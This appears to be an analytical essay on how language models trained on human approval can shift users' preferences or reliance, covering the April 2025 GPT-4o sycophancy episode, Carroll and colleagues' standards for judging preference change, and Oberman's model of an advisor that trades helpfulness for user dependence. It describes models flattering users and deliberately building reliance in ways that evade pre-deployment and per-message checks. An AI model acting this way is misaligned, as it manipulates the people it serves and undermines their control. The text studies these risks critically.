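When people judge a language model's reply after reading it, the reply may have affected their judgement. They may approve of it because it is right, but also because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides a mistake. Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore liken the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback to judging a whole interaction by the preferences a person has at the end. Under that standard, a model can be rewarded for influencing someone within a single reply, so training it over a short horizon does not prevent such influence.

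In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that went wrong in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour.

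Standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. An earlier OpenAI statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

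The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to win approval can do well on all of these. But the account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also provides no evidence that users' preferences changed. Many people probably liked agreement before the update, and the model gave them more of it.

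Sycophantic advice may still change what people intend to do. Akbulut and colleagues cite research which found that language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, and that exposure to such advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others. A system could record that someone approved of its advice while their friendship was getting worse.

### Which preferences should count

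Penalising preference shifts requires a standard for judging them, and the same shift can look good or bad depending on whether the person judges it before or after it happens. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight standards and find that each one goes wrong in some case.

People's earlier preferences deserve the most weight when they have asked to be held to them. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to order fast food, that instruction gives it a reason to refuse. But relying on initial preferences would also hold Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, to the unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed when he started. If he began to question those patterns, a chatbot trained on his initial preferences would steer him back toward them.

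Later preferences can reflect experience that earlier ones lacked. Someone who has learned to enjoy opera is in a better position to judge the lessons than the beginner who found them dull. But a system judged by a person's later preferences can shape those preferences to favor what it did. Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about her health until she was content with a bad diet, and she would then approve of what it had done. Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment doesn't solve this, because a system judged by that standard does better by converting Bob.

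Judging the system by the preferences people would have had without it avoids this problem, because changes the system causes don't count in its favor. This standard also allows for preferences that would have changed anyway. If Charlie would have come to question his thinking on his own, the chatbot should serve the preferences he would have reached. But some people would have got worse without help, and helping them change is the purpose of therapy. The standard is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe the life a person would have led without the system. Showing people random recommendations only roughly approximates that life, since a random feed can change people too.

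The remaining standard is the preferences a person would endorse on reflection. By this standard, the opera lessons can be acceptable and the conspiracy videos unacceptable, whichever came first. But someone has to decide what counts as good reflection, and Infante and colleagues' example of the cake and the fruit suggests that reflection may not always produce an answer. A system that supplies the information and arguments for the reflection could also influence the result.

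A person can have a settled and sincere preference for a life they would dislike once they were living it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he dislikes the life once he is living it. Encouraging him fits his initial preferences, those he would have had if left alone and, if he has thought the matter through, those he endorses on reflection, but it does not fit the preferences he has as a poet.

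Carroll and colleagues propose that a system should influence a person only if every version of that person, before or after any change the system could cause, would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system should choose one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. This rule protects both Bob and Derek, but it would also rule out much that people value, because a single version's objection can block a change. In Bob's case, the only policy it permits is doing nothing.

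The mathematics alone cannot determine whether a change in what someone wants is good. If the videos taught Bob to enjoy exercise, which he had always hated, the numbers could be the same, yet many people would welcome the change. One difference is that Bob might have asked for help with exercise. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about being influenced. Asking people beforehand which changes they would welcome would distinguish Bob's two cases, but it would not protect Derek, who might gladly have asked for encouragement.

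These conflicts arise only when the different versions of a person want different things. Someone who wants a quiet room near Lisbon will probably still be glad they chose it after a week there. The choice of standard matters more for systems that people use every day to decide what to watch, what to believe or how to deal with their families.

### Reliance that grows through advice

People can lose control over their choices even if their preferences never change, so that all these standards agree. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes as follows:

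ε_next = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later cannot find the way alone.

The system's reward is the user's approval, which the model assumes is higher when the user relies on it more. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, with η = 0, or a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The second kind costs c in approval now and raises approval later. It is worth sending if the system values the next round at more than γ* times the present one:

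γ* = c / (α × η + c × (1 − δ))

Here α is the extra approval that comes with full reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which makes γ* about 0.91. A system with a discount factor of 0.95 is above that threshold, so always giving the helpful answer is not its best policy. But if reliance faded by 5% per round, γ* would rise to just over 0.95, and this would become its best policy.

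The length of the relationship matters too. Suppose the system's memory and the person's reliance both start afresh with each session. A message that builds reliance in the first round pays off a little in every later round of that session:

| Rounds in a session | Later approval gained, discounted | Approval lost now |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.102 | 0.100 |

The best policy therefore builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. With no limit on session length, the system would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time, and then give only helpful answers.

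In this example, the person chooses between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't, and always picks the hard one when acting alone. Both kinds of message recommend the easy task. The share of value the person can no longer be sure of getting equals ε, so it grows from zero to 47%.

A check before deployment would miss this loss, because at launch the person ignores the advice and it can do no harm. Checking each message separately would also miss it, because no message can change behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, so every message passes automatically. Oberman proves that a guarantee cannot rule out a nearly total loss if it considers only reliance at launch and ignores how far ahead the system looks. Testers who held a few short conversations with the system might see only helpful answers, although the same system would build reliance in a longer relationship.

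Two safeguards partly work in the model. A cap on reliance that the conversation cannot change limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Frequent enough resets remove the incentive to build reliance, but they also erase memory that users may find valuable. Neither safeguard reverses the consequences of advice the person has already taken.

The model leaves out a common response to advice, which is to use it to make one's own plan. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model's assumption that reliance raises approval also needs testing. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study reported taking more of the AI's advice as the days passed, but this does not show that the AI's messages caused the increase, or that participants took advice against their own interests.

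Oberman leaves changes in preferences to future work, so the person in the model values the hard task as much after 64 rounds as at the start. But the person accepts the easy task more and more often, so an assistant that inferred preferences from choices would conclude that the person had come to like it.
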